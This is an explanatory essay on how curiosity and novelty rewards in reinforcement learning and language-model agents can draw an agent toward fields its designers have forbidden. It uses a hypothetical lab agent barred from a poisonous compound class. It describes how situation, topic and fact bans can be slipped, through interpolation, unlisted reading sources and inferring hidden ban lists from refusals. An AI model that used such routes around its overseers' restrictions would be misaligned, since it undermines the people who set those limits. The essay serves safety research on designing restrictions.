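# Curiosity, novelty and information-gain rewards and the pull toward forbidden knowledge

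## What curiosity rewards are and what it means to declare a field off limits

A curiosity reward, or intrinsic reward, is a number that an artificial agent computes from its own learning, surprise or control and tries to maximise alongside the reward for its task. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version in 1991, and researchers have since used many others to make learning agents explore. Most of them reward the agent for finding what it has not yet seen or understood. This causes a problem when designers want the agent to avoid a field of knowledge. The reward for permitted work shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with it, but the reward available in the forbidden field stays the same because the agent has not explored it.

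Few of today's research agents run on such a reward. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents built on language models mostly explore by chance, drawing varied outputs from a fixed model rather than choosing actions for what they could learn from them. One exception is *AutoDiscovery*, in which Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model datasets but no research question. Their system proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and earns reward when the result moves the model's belief from one side of 50% to the other. Across 21 datasets, with up to 500 hypotheses for each, it found 5 to 29% more such surprises than competing search methods. The reward does not distinguish surprises the designers would welcome from those they would rather the system had never looked for.

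### The task reward and the curiosity term

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step and picks an action, and the environment gives it a reward and a new state. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the return for an open-ended task as the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number from 0 up to 1) once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29.

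Yuan (2022) explains in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 counts only the immediate reward, and that it becomes farsighted as γ nears 1. This matters for forbidden fields because they are seldom one step away. A reward of 10 that lies a hundred steps off counts as about 3.7 at γ = 0.99 and as less than a thousandth at γ = 0.9. A farsighted agent will therefore go through many steps with little reward to reach a rich unexplored region.

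Designers add a curiosity term when success on the task is rare. An agent that never stumbles on a reward has nothing to learn from. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out, some rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. Language models trained to reason face a similar problem: *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that typically only the final answer earns a correctness signal, while the steps that lead to it earn nothing. The usual remedy is a weighted sum, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives in its common form:

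r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

Here r_extrinsic is the reward for the task, r_intrinsic is the curiosity reward, and β sets how much curiosity counts. With the task reward switched off, Burda and colleagues' agent still found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Their best agent, which used both rewards, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

β is in effect an exchange rate. At β = 0.5, an experiment that is useless for the task but worth 3 units of curiosity (so 1.5 after weighting) beats a useful one worth 1 unit of task reward. Designers typically fix β by hand, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and Amayuelas and colleagues count the weighing of the two terms among the open problems for agents that act through language and software tools. The curiosity term also changes the problem the agent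 is solving. If the term persists, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns, it can pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task. In ordinary exploration the term tends to fade as the agent gets to know its surroundings. In a field the agent never enters, it has no occasion to fade.

The main curiosity rewards differ in what they measure:

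- **Prediction error** pays for how wrong the agent's forecast of the next observation turned out to be.
- **Visit counts** support a bonus that is high in situations the agent has rarely met and falls each time it returns.
- **Random network distillation (RND)** pays the error a trained network makes in imitating a fixed random network, which is large on unfamiliar inputs and so works as a rough visit count.
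- **Information gain** pays for how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs.
- **Compression progress** pays for the bits the agent saves in describing its past data after it improves its model.
- **Empowerment** pays for being in a position from which the agent's actions can strongly influence what it observes later.

### Entropy and mutual information, with a coin

Several of these rewards are measured in bits, and two quantities from information theory are enough to understand them. The first, entropy, measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose possible values have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Two equally likely outcomes, as with a fair coin, have an entropy of 1 bit (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero.

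*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes mutual information as the expected reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a friend who has peeked reports the right side nine times in ten. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. This amount would range from 0 bits if the friend guessed at random to 1 bit if the friend were always right.

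Information gain measures how much a single observation changes the agent's beliefs. Its average over all possible observations, weighted by their probability, is the mutual information. A designer can therefore calculate the expected reward for learning a hidden fact before the agent learns it. The coin example also illustrates empowerment, which measures how much information an agent can send from its actions to its observations. This is 1 bit if the agent can choose which side of the coin faces up and then sees it, and zero if the agent can only toss the coin.

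Some curiosity rewards favour random observations that teach the agent nothing useful. Each toss of a coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, yet a thousand tosses teach nothing about anything else. Burda and colleagues note that agents rewarded for prediction error are drawn to random events such as coin tosses and television static. Viteri and colleagues give an example with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. Play keeps the display running, and its random digits and colours follow a rule the agent already knows. If the odds are even that the alarm never rings, inspection provides exactly 1 bit of information about the machine, and the display provides none. Yet the policies that maximise a reward for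 surprising observations all skip the inspection, as do those that maximise empowerment and those that maximise a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more.

If the startup answer were the forbidden fact, these agents would leave it alone even without a ban, because the display gives them more reward. But an agent rewarded for information about the machine would have a reason to look. How strongly a restricted field attracts an agent therefore depends on which curiosity reward the designers chose and how they defined the field's boundary.

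### Three ways to declare a no-go area

A no-go area is a set of situations, questions or facts that the designers have declared the agent must not investigate. Declaring situations off limits is different from declaring questions off limits, and both are different from declaring facts off limits. For example, suppose an agent runs an automated laboratory to find better solvents. It can order syntheses, measure samples, run simulations and read the chemical literature. Its designers bar it from one class of compounds, class K, because some members are potent poisons. They most fear that the agent will work out which structural feature makes those members so poisonous.

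**A situation ban** lists forbidden states and actions. The agent may not order the synthesis of a class K compound, put one in the measuring chamber or open a certain folder in the database. The ban's great advantage is that a short program can enforce it without understanding any chemistry. But it doesn't cover what the agent can learn by a route nobody listed. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the general reason. This kind of curiosity is directed at a "known unknown", which many different sets of observations can settle. For example, a reader who wants to know how a novel ends can read on or ask someone who has finished it. The ban also blocks things it should allow. If a drum of waste turns out to contain a class K contaminant, the agent may not test it, even to help someone dispose of it safely.

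**A topic ban** forbids questions about class K, whether the agent would answer them from the literature, in a simulator or by lab experiment. Enforcing it requires a person or a model to judge what each question is about, which is easier when hypotheses are structured. In AutoDiscovery, a hypothesis is a statement that some relation holds between certain variables in a certain context, so a filter could reject every hypothesis that mentions class K. The filter would still miss a study of how potency changes with structure in two permitted classes, J and L, that lie on either side of K, even though the agent could infer the answer for K by interpolation.

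**A fact ban** forbids the agent from learning about a named variable. Here the variable X is the structural feature that makes class K compounds potent, and the designers require that the agent's observations give it zero bits of new information about X, or no more than a small allowance. The ban covers the study of J and L, because the study's results shift the agent's beliefs about X.

The fact ban also has gaps. It covers only the facts someone thought to name, so it misses an unsuspected second hazard of class K. It does not restrict what the agent makes, and an agent that synthesised a kilogram of class K and sealed it unmeasured might learn nothing about X. Read strictly, the ban could also rule out much ordinary chemistry, because many permitted studies reveal a little about X. This problem is called leakage and needs separate treatment. Finally, the ban applies only to changes in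 belief. Amayuelas and colleagues stress that language models start with a great deal of knowledge from training, which has to be separated from what the agent learns on the job. An agent that learned X from its training text would satisfy the ban from the start, even though it already knows the fact the ban was meant to protect.

| What the agent does | Situation ban | Topic ban | Fact ban on X |
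|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a class K compound and measures its potency | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| Reads an old article on the potency of class K, in a folder nobody listed | misses it | stops it | stops it |
| Measures classes J and L and interpolates | misses it | misses it | stops it |
| Discovers by simulation an unsuspected second hazard of class K | misses it | stops it | misses it |
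| Makes a class K compound and seals it unmeasured | stops it | misses it, as no question is involved | misses it |
| Tests waste for traces of class K so that staff can dispose of it | stops it, wrongly | stops it, wrongly | allows it, if the test reveals nothing about X |

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) draws a distinction that helps in choosing between these bans. In a data hazard, specific data create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a prepared developer can fill in the details. A fact ban suits a data hazard, since the designers can specify the datum. An idea hazard needs a topic ban, because nobody can list in advance all the facts that the idea would lead to. For a research agent, the fact ban probably comes closest to what people mean by forbidden knowledge. It is also the hardest of the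 three to write down and check, so in practice designers will also need a situation ban for the things that must never happen in the laboratory.

### What the agent would pay

Once the boundary of the no-go area is set, we can measure an agent's attitude to entering by offering it two options that differ only in whether they enter the area, and finding the most reward it would give up to enter. Researchers already measure animals' attraction to information this way. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which an animal can choose an option that signals early whether food is coming, though the animal can't use the information. Pigeons and starlings choose that option even when it is five times less profitable than the alternative. Under a strict definition cited in *Comparative curiosity*, an animal shows curiosity only if it sacrifices reward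 for information, the information has no strategic use, and the animal gives up more reward when more information is on offer.

If an animal or agent gives up reward to get information, something draws it to that information, but the choice alone doesn't show what. Ajuwon and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether the birds value information at all or whether the signal that announces food has itself become rewarding. The cause is easier to investigate in an artificial agent, because its designers can switch off the curiosity term and offer the same choice again. Amayuelas and colleagues propose this as a test of curiosity. The agent should prefer the more informative of two actions with similar task value, and the preference should vanish when the intrinsic signal is removed. The reward given up can then be divided into a part caused by curiosity and a part caused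 by everything else, and four terms follow.

- **Attraction**: the agent will give up reward to enter the no-go area.
- **Avoidance**: the agent will give up reward to stay out.
- **Reward-level indifference**: the curiosity reward adds nothing to the price in either direction.
- **Overall indifference**: nothing the agent is rewarded for, curiosity included, adds anything to the price in either direction.

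Suppose the solvent agent can spend a week on class K, which is forbidden, or on class J, which is permitted. K would bring 5 units of task reward and J would bring 4. Curiosity, after weighting by β, adds 3 for K and 2 for J. The agent would give up as much as (5 − 4) + (3 − 2) = 2 units of reward to work on K, which is attraction. If the designers make the curiosity reward the same for both, the agent reaches reward-level indifference, but it would still give up 1 unit to work on K because K is more useful for the task. That remainder is instrumental interest. If they instead set the curiosity reward for K to zero and leave J's at 2, the total becomes (5 − 4) + (0 − 2) = −1, and the agent would give up 1 unit to avoid K. Setting the curiosity reward for a forbidden field to zero is therefore different from making the agent indifferent to it, as long as permitted work still earns a curiosity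 reward.

Overall indifference is much harder to achieve. *Uncertainty and Denial* describes the classical theory of decisions, in which a person should be indifferent to information that cannot affect any decision. A fact about class K meets that condition only if it is useless for everything the agent is rewarded for. That will seldom be true for a research agent whose task is anywhere near the forbidden field.

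Penalising an agent for entering a forbidden field can give it bad incentives, so the aim is indifference rather than avoidance. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the danger with a robot at a concert. The robot hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear one. A robot that maximises both rewards gives everybody a wristband. The designers wanted its reward to depend on the wristbands without giving it a motive to influence who gets one, and the paper calls this lack of motive indifference. Similarly, a large penalty for touching anything in class K would give the solvent agent a motive to influence what counts as class K, and the agent would also drop useful work on harmless neighbouring compounds. Work on switching agents off has settled on a similar standard, and *AI Safety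 Gridworlds* (2017) looks for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish indifference from what they call effective disbelief, in which an agent behaves as if some event could never happen. An agent that effectively disbelieved in spills of class K would see no point in precautions against them. An indifferent agent isn't drawn to the forbidden area, but it makes no effort to stay out either, and will go through it if that is the shortest path to a permitted result. The ban therefore still has to be enforced by something other than indifference.

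### Attention hazard

Declaring a field off limits also shows the agent where to find unexplored material. Bostrom calls the general problem an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to potent ideas or data raises the risk even when they are already "known". Someone looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of possibilities to search, and a list of what others worry about most shortens the search. Trying to hide an idea can make things worse, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom adds that "secrets have a special allure" and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

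Bostrom had human readers in mind, but for an agent with a novelty bonus the inference is more mechanical and probably more reliable. If the designers have kept the agent out of a region, it has not been there, and the novelty bonus for going there is intact. Bans on topics and facts may reveal more than a list of forbidden places does. Ady and colleagues adopt an account in which a learner can be curious about something it does not know once it has concepts for everything the question is about. An agent that had never thought to connect class K with a structural cause of potency would get that idea from the wording of the ban.

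There is some evidence that forbidding a concept keeps it active inside a language model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple detectors to recognise a concept in the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared prompts that told the model to avoid the concept with prompts that left it out. Averaged over the whole text, the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was up to 0.63 higher under the prohibition, even though the model obeyed and never produced the concept. When measured only at the last word, the gap peaked at 0.28 in an early layer and then shrank. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that forbidden concepts rebound right after an instruction not to mention them, and that the rebound is stronger after long or related distracting text.

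The effect on behaviour looks smaller. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) forbade a 7-billion-parameter model to use particular words. The instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model broke the rule and in 13% of those where it kept it. Most failures came from weak or absent suppression. The three experiments used small models and single words, and none involved a curiosity reward, so they support only the conclusion that naming a thing in a prompt does not make a model disregard it.

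Designers can hide the list of off-limits topics from the agent by putting it in the code that computes the reward or in a filter outside the agent. This probably delays the agent's discovery of what is on the list more than it prevents it, because an agent that learns from refused requests can use them to infer what is off limits.

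## What novelty bonuses pay in a field nobody has visited

How much an agent can gain by entering a forbidden area depends on how its bonus measures novelty. A program can count visits when there are only a few possible situations, but not when it sees camera images, lab reports or sentences, because almost every one is new in some detail. For these, researchers used a trained network's errors as the bonus. Two error-based bonuses became standard, but the effect of a ban on them is easiest to calculate using the older visit count.

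### The intrinsic curiosity module

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wanted to reward an agent for surprising consequences of its own actions, but not for every unpredictable change on the screen. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for mispredicting pixels would keep watching, even though the leaves don't affect it.

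Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) works in four steps:

1. An encoder φ turns each observation s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model compares the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder trains together with this model, so it learns to keep whatever helps with the guess and has no incentive to keep anything else.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′).
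4. The agent receives the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, scaled by a factor η:

r_intrinsic = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Suppose η = 1, there are two features, and the solvent agent's forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) for some synthesis. If the result is (0.3, 0.4), the reward is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. If the result is (0.9, −0.3), the reward is ½ × (0.49 + 0.64), or about 0.57. Every permitted experiment also trains the forward model, so the rewards for permitted chemistry gradually shrink.

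The forbidden compounds of class K supply no training examples, but their bonus may still fall a little. If they behave like the permitted neighbouring classes J and L, the forward model will learn something about K from those classes, but it will keep making errors wherever K behaves differently. K differs from J and L in its unusual toxicity, so the bonus would be largest near the fact the designers most want to protect.

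### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues did away with forecasting in their RND paper. They use two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns an observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared error that remains:

r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

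The target's output can be used to compute a bonus, even though it has no meaning in itself, because the predictor has learned to copy it only on inputs similar to those the agent has already seen.

Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros, which stood for familiar situations, and images of one other digit, varying the proportions while holding the total fixed. The error on fresh images of the other digit fell as its share of the training data grew. With ordinary training, the predictor did not learn to copy the target everywhere, which a powerful enough predictor might do and which would remove the bonus for unvisited places. Work on classes J and L would therefore probably lower the RND bonus for class K without removing it.

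RND bases its bonus on the observation itself, regardless of how the agent obtained it. An unfamiliar article about class K can earn the agent as large a bonus as an unfamiliar measurement of it. A situation ban that covers only laboratory actions would leave the bonus for reading in place.

### Counting visits

The count bonus is β/√n for a situation that the agent has visited n times. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces it to algorithms from 2008, which added it to make agents optimistic about options they had rarely tried. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average of n measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus therefore halves when the number of visits quadruples.

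Take β = 1 and three fields of research. The agent has visited a mature permitted field 10,000 times and a young permitted field 100 times. It has been in the restricted field once, perhaps by accident. (With no visits at all, the formula would give an infinite bonus.)

| Field | Visits now | Bonus now | Visits later | Bonus later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature, permitted | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
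| Young, permitted | 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Restricted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first the novelty bonus is 10 times as large in the restricted field as in the young one. By the time the young field has also had 10,000 visits, it is 100 times as large. The restricted field stays novel because the agent obeys the ban, which keeps that field's count at 1.

The ratio exaggerates the effect on a single decision. To visit the restricted field once instead of the young one, the agent would give up 0.9 units of task reward now and 0.99 once the young field has matured. The effect is much larger for a longer stay. The next 100 visits to the restricted field would bring 18.6 units in total, while the same number of visits to the young field would bring 8.3 units now and only 1.0 once it has matured. The task reward the agent would give up for a stay of 100 visits therefore rises from about 10 units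 to almost 18. An agent that followed the bonus alone would stay in the restricted field until the bonus there had fallen to the level of the best permitted alternative, which would take about 100 visits now and about 10,000 once the young field has matured.

The restricted field's advantage also depends on the exact formula. Burda and colleagues note that earlier work had also used 1/n. With that bonus, the advantage would grow from 100 times to 10,000 times. Their own code also divides the curiosity reward by a running estimate of how much curiosity returns vary, to keep the reward on a steady scale. But the divisor can shrink as permitted work becomes familiar. If it fell from 0.1 to 0.01, an unchanged raw bonus of 1 for the restricted field would count as 100 instead of 10.

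### A bonus the agent has never collected

A large bonus behind a fence doesn't by itself draw in an agent that learns by trial and error, because its policy changes only in response to rewards it receives. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros on curiosity alone, and it got through a little over 30% of the first level. Crossing a pit at 38% takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent kept falling in, so it never received any signal that there was anything beyond the pit. On another level, the agent got stuck at a hard point, its curiosity reward ran out and its policy slowly degenerated, which Pathak and colleagues compare loosely to boredom. A perfectly sealed field might have the same effect on an agent instead of tempting it to enter.

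I expect few real bans to keep an agent out of a field that completely. Burda and colleagues describe short-lived novelty rewards as stepping-stones to nearby novel states, so unfamiliar work close to the boundary can lead an agent towards the restricted field. A single accidental visit also gives training something to reinforce. And an agent that plans ahead and has some idea of what its reward measures can work out, without ever visiting the field, that going there would bring a high reward.

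The RND agent was poor at long-term planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, it had to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that gave an immediate reward. The novelty bonus was too small to teach it to do this, and Burda and colleagues concluded that their method could not handle coordinated decisions over long periods. Designers shouldn't count on a research agent that plans its experiments weeks ahead to have the same weakness.

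### The noisy television

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) contains the classic demonstration of how randomness can trap a prediction-error agent. The researchers trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly with prediction error as the only reward. They did not see randomness trap their agents in the games, so they built an environment designed to cause this.

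The environment was a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stand still. Agents with only this task reward never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with features from an inverse model like Pathak's, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The study shows the slowdown in learning curves and doesn't give a single figure for it.

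This happens because the study defines the reward as surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the agent's model assigned to what happened next. Even with a perfect model, the average surprisal equals the entropy of the event. A television with 16 equally likely channels therefore gives an average of 4 bits per press, as much on the thousandth press as on the first. If a new room gives 40 bits in total while the agent gets to know it, and nothing afterwards, the television matches that total in ten presses and exceeds it from then on.

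Pathak's features were meant to prevent this, and in one test they did. When white noise replaced 40% of the image, the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score in a maze task, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled. But that agent had no influence over the noise. In the television maze, the agent changed the channel, so an encoder trained to identify the agent's last action is likely to register the screen. Burda and colleagues conclude that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress.

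The same trap appeared by accident in the RND paper. The researchers had set the games to randomly repeat the agent's previous action, a standard precaution against memorised solutions. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for forecasting errors kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because the random repeats made it impossible to predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. Its average final score was 400, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, an article about both studies, compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

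OpenAI calls RND immune to the problem because the target's output depends only on the observation, so the predictor can learn it without having to forecast random events. But an agent watching a screen that showed a new picture each time would still receive an RND bonus until the predictor had learned to copy the target on pictures of that sort. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, found that another remedy, rewarding changes in belief, made agents in mazes resilient to such traps.

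Noise could draw the solvent agent toward class K or keep it away. An erratic instrument in the permitted laboratory might keep a prediction-error agent away from class K, and repairing the instrument would then remove an unplanned protection. If the measurements of class K were the noisy ones instead, the agent would keep receiving reward from the forbidden field after it had learned everything there was to learn.

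### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues also report that once their RND agent has collected all the game rewards it knows how to obtain reliably, it often "keeps interacting with potentially dangerous objects". In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game.

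"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that the behaviour "might be related" to the difficulty of reaching dangerous states, which makes them rarer than safer ones in the agent's past experience. The paper doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or test this explanation, but it fits the way the bonus works. The agent is rewarded for rarity rather than for danger itself, and dangerous situations stay rare because few attempts reach them and few last long. A ban also keeps a situation rare, so I'd expect an RND agent to treat a forbidden field much as this one treated the skull.

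One design choice probably reduced the penalty for taking risks. Burda and colleagues let the agent's future curiosity reward carry on past "game over", so when it died it lost only the time needed to play its way back. They defend this with the example of a player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room, who would be too cautious if all future reward ended with the game. Having to replay still deters the agent somewhat, and in the large-scale study curious agents avoided dying because death returned them to a part of the game they already knew well. But the deterrent is limited. If the solvent agent's designers ended its session whenever it touched class K, and its curiosity reward carried on across sessions in the same way, it would lose only some hours going back over familiar work.

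### Novelty bonuses in language models

Those experiments are now eight years old, and their agents had learned only from the game they were playing. For language models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes the main exploration tool as an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choice of next word uncertain. The bonus depends on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, so a restricted topic earns no extra reward merely because the model has not explored it.

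However, true novelty bonuses have become more common. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists versions based on RND, on count-style optimism, and on how much an answer's meaning or the model's internal state differs from earlier ones. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) computes an RND bonus from a language model's internal activations, but keeps exploration separate from the model it finally trains.

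*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) revived the visit count for mathematical reasoning and database queries. Each time a state comes up, the program labels it with a new row of random +1s and −1s, and a network learns to predict the label. The network's best prediction is the average of the labels so far. After one visit, that average is a row of +1s and −1s, so the mean of its squares is 1. After 100 visits, the labels largely cancel, and the mean square is about 0.01. The mean square of the network's output therefore estimates 1/n after n visits, without the program storing a count. The program adds up these estimates over a whole answer and takes the square root of the total. For a single step, this gives 1/√n, as in the example above.

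Zhang and colleagues point out that a model reasoning on its own faces no randomness from outside, since its next state is just the text so far plus the word it has chosen. It therefore can't keep earning novelty bonuses from outside noise, such as a television showing static. An agent that runs instruments or searches the web loses that advantage. They give the bonus only for the highest values, only where several neighbouring words share them, and never for irrelevant material such as program code in a mathematics problem. They exclude this material to reduce noise rather than for safety, but it means that designers already withhold novelty rewards from some kinds of content.

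Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) also tried counts in *CDE* but gave them up. Their program turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the visits to each cell. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts could not separate one line of reasoning from another. If the solvent agent's count lumped class K with class J, the agent would get no larger a bonus for K than for J. How strongly a count bonus attracts an agent to a forbidden field therefore depends on whether the representation used for counting separates that field from permitted ones.

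One of the bonuses they used instead is the answer's average surprisal, −(1/T) Σ log π(word), where T is the number of words in the answer and π(word) is the probability the model gave to each word. An answer whose words each had a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one whose words each had a probability of 0.05 scores 3.0. This bonus could work against safety training, because teaching a model to refuse questions about class K makes answers about class K improbable, and the bonus rewards improbable answers. The effect might be small if refusal training mostly changes the opening words, because the formula averages over the whole answer. Designers who combine the two should test for it.

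Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward and reduce its weight during training. They report a gain of about 3 points on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark. The cap stops novelty from making up for a wrong answer, but among correct answers the bonus still favours those less familiar to the model. If a restricted method and a permitted one both solved the problem, the restricted method could therefore receive a higher reward.

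### Agents that see, and searches for molecules

Prediction error has also returned as a reward in agents that combine language with vision. In *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model describes in words what it expects to see next. A small network translates the model's internal representation of that prediction into visual features, and the agent earns reward for the gap between these and the features of the actual next image. Success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose from 79% to 85%. The curiosity weight β worked best between 0.1 and 0.3, and at 0.5 it distracted the agent from its task.

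Li and colleagues' curiosity reward tended to vanish too early because the small network learned its task quickly. They fixed this by resetting that network to random weights whenever its progress stalled, which restored the reward for familiar situations. In the visit-count example, a similar reset would return every count to 1 and give all three fields the same bonus, so the restricted field's advantage would have to build up again from nothing. The resets were designed to sustain exploration, and nobody appears to have tested whether they reduce the pull toward a restricted field. They also leave the visual encoder unchanged, so they would probably not remove the advantage completely.

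The closest work to the solvent agent is in chemistry. *Curiosity in exploring chemical space* (Thiede, Krenn and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to use a novelty bonus for designing molecules. A network predicted a chemical property of each molecule the agent built, and the agent was rewarded for the network's errors. Averaged over three runs, the best score for resemblance to approved drugs rose from 0.889 without curiosity to 0.918 with it. On a task to design molecules similar to the painkiller celecoxib, the best score rose from 0.186 to 0.239. In all three of the paper's tasks, the best agents used the highest curiosity weight tested. The agents had no filter for stability or ease of synthesis, and some of the winning molecules look odd to a chemist. The network learned only from molecules the agent had made, so its errors, and hence the reward, would stay high for any class of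 molecules the agent never made.

Later systems use RND for the same purpose. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* explains that RND encourages variety without looking up every molecule the system has already made. Novelty can also count against an output, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats it as a reason for pessimism. In *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (2024), a molecule receives the novelty bonus only if its task score reaches a set threshold. Under that rule, the solvent agent would earn no novelty bonus for a class K compound that dissolved things badly, but it would earn both rewards for one that was an excellent solvent.

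## What information gain and compression progress pay for restricted knowledge

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for meeting unfamiliar things even if it learns nothing from them, whereas information gain and compression progress reward it only for learning. This makes these two rewards better suited to a research agent, but it also ties them directly to the kind of knowledge that a fact ban is meant to protect.

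### Expected information gain

Suppose the solvent agent has narrowed down X, the structural feature that makes class K so potent, to eight candidates that it thinks equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One forbidden test would show whether X is among four of them. Either result would leave four candidates, so the agent would gain 1 bit. A cruder test would check a single candidate. It has one chance in eight of identifying X, for a gain of 3 bits, and otherwise rules out only that candidate, for a gain of 0.19 bits. Its expected gain is 0.54 bits, so the agent would prefer the first test.

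Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, give the general formula. If p(x) is the agent's belief in candidate x before an observation o, and p(x|o) its belief afterwards, the gain is

Σ p(x|o) log₂ [p(x|o) / p(x)]

The expected gain is the average of this over all possible observations. Sun and colleagues work out how to plan for it. The value of an action is its expected gain plus the gain the agent can expect from the best actions that follow. An agent that plans this way will take a step from which it learns nothing, such as asking for access to a locked database, if the step leads to informative data later. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, so a real agent has to approximate the calculation.

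### Agents that seek only knowledge

Some theorists have studied agents whose only goal is to gain information. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, developed one as an alternative to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. Unlike AIXI, Orseau's agent doesn't need a teacher to set its rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world completely.

The agent starts with every computer program that could be generating its observations, and it tries to rule out as many of them as possible by seeking observations it considers improbable. This works in a world without randomness, because an observation the agent did not expect must contradict some of the programs. But in a random world, the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, as Orseau told Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

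Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by changing what the agent maximises. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set the two versions side by side. For a single observation e, they come to:

- Entropy-seeking (the older agent): Σ ξ(e) log₂ [1/ξ(e)]
- Information-seeking (the newer agent): Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)]

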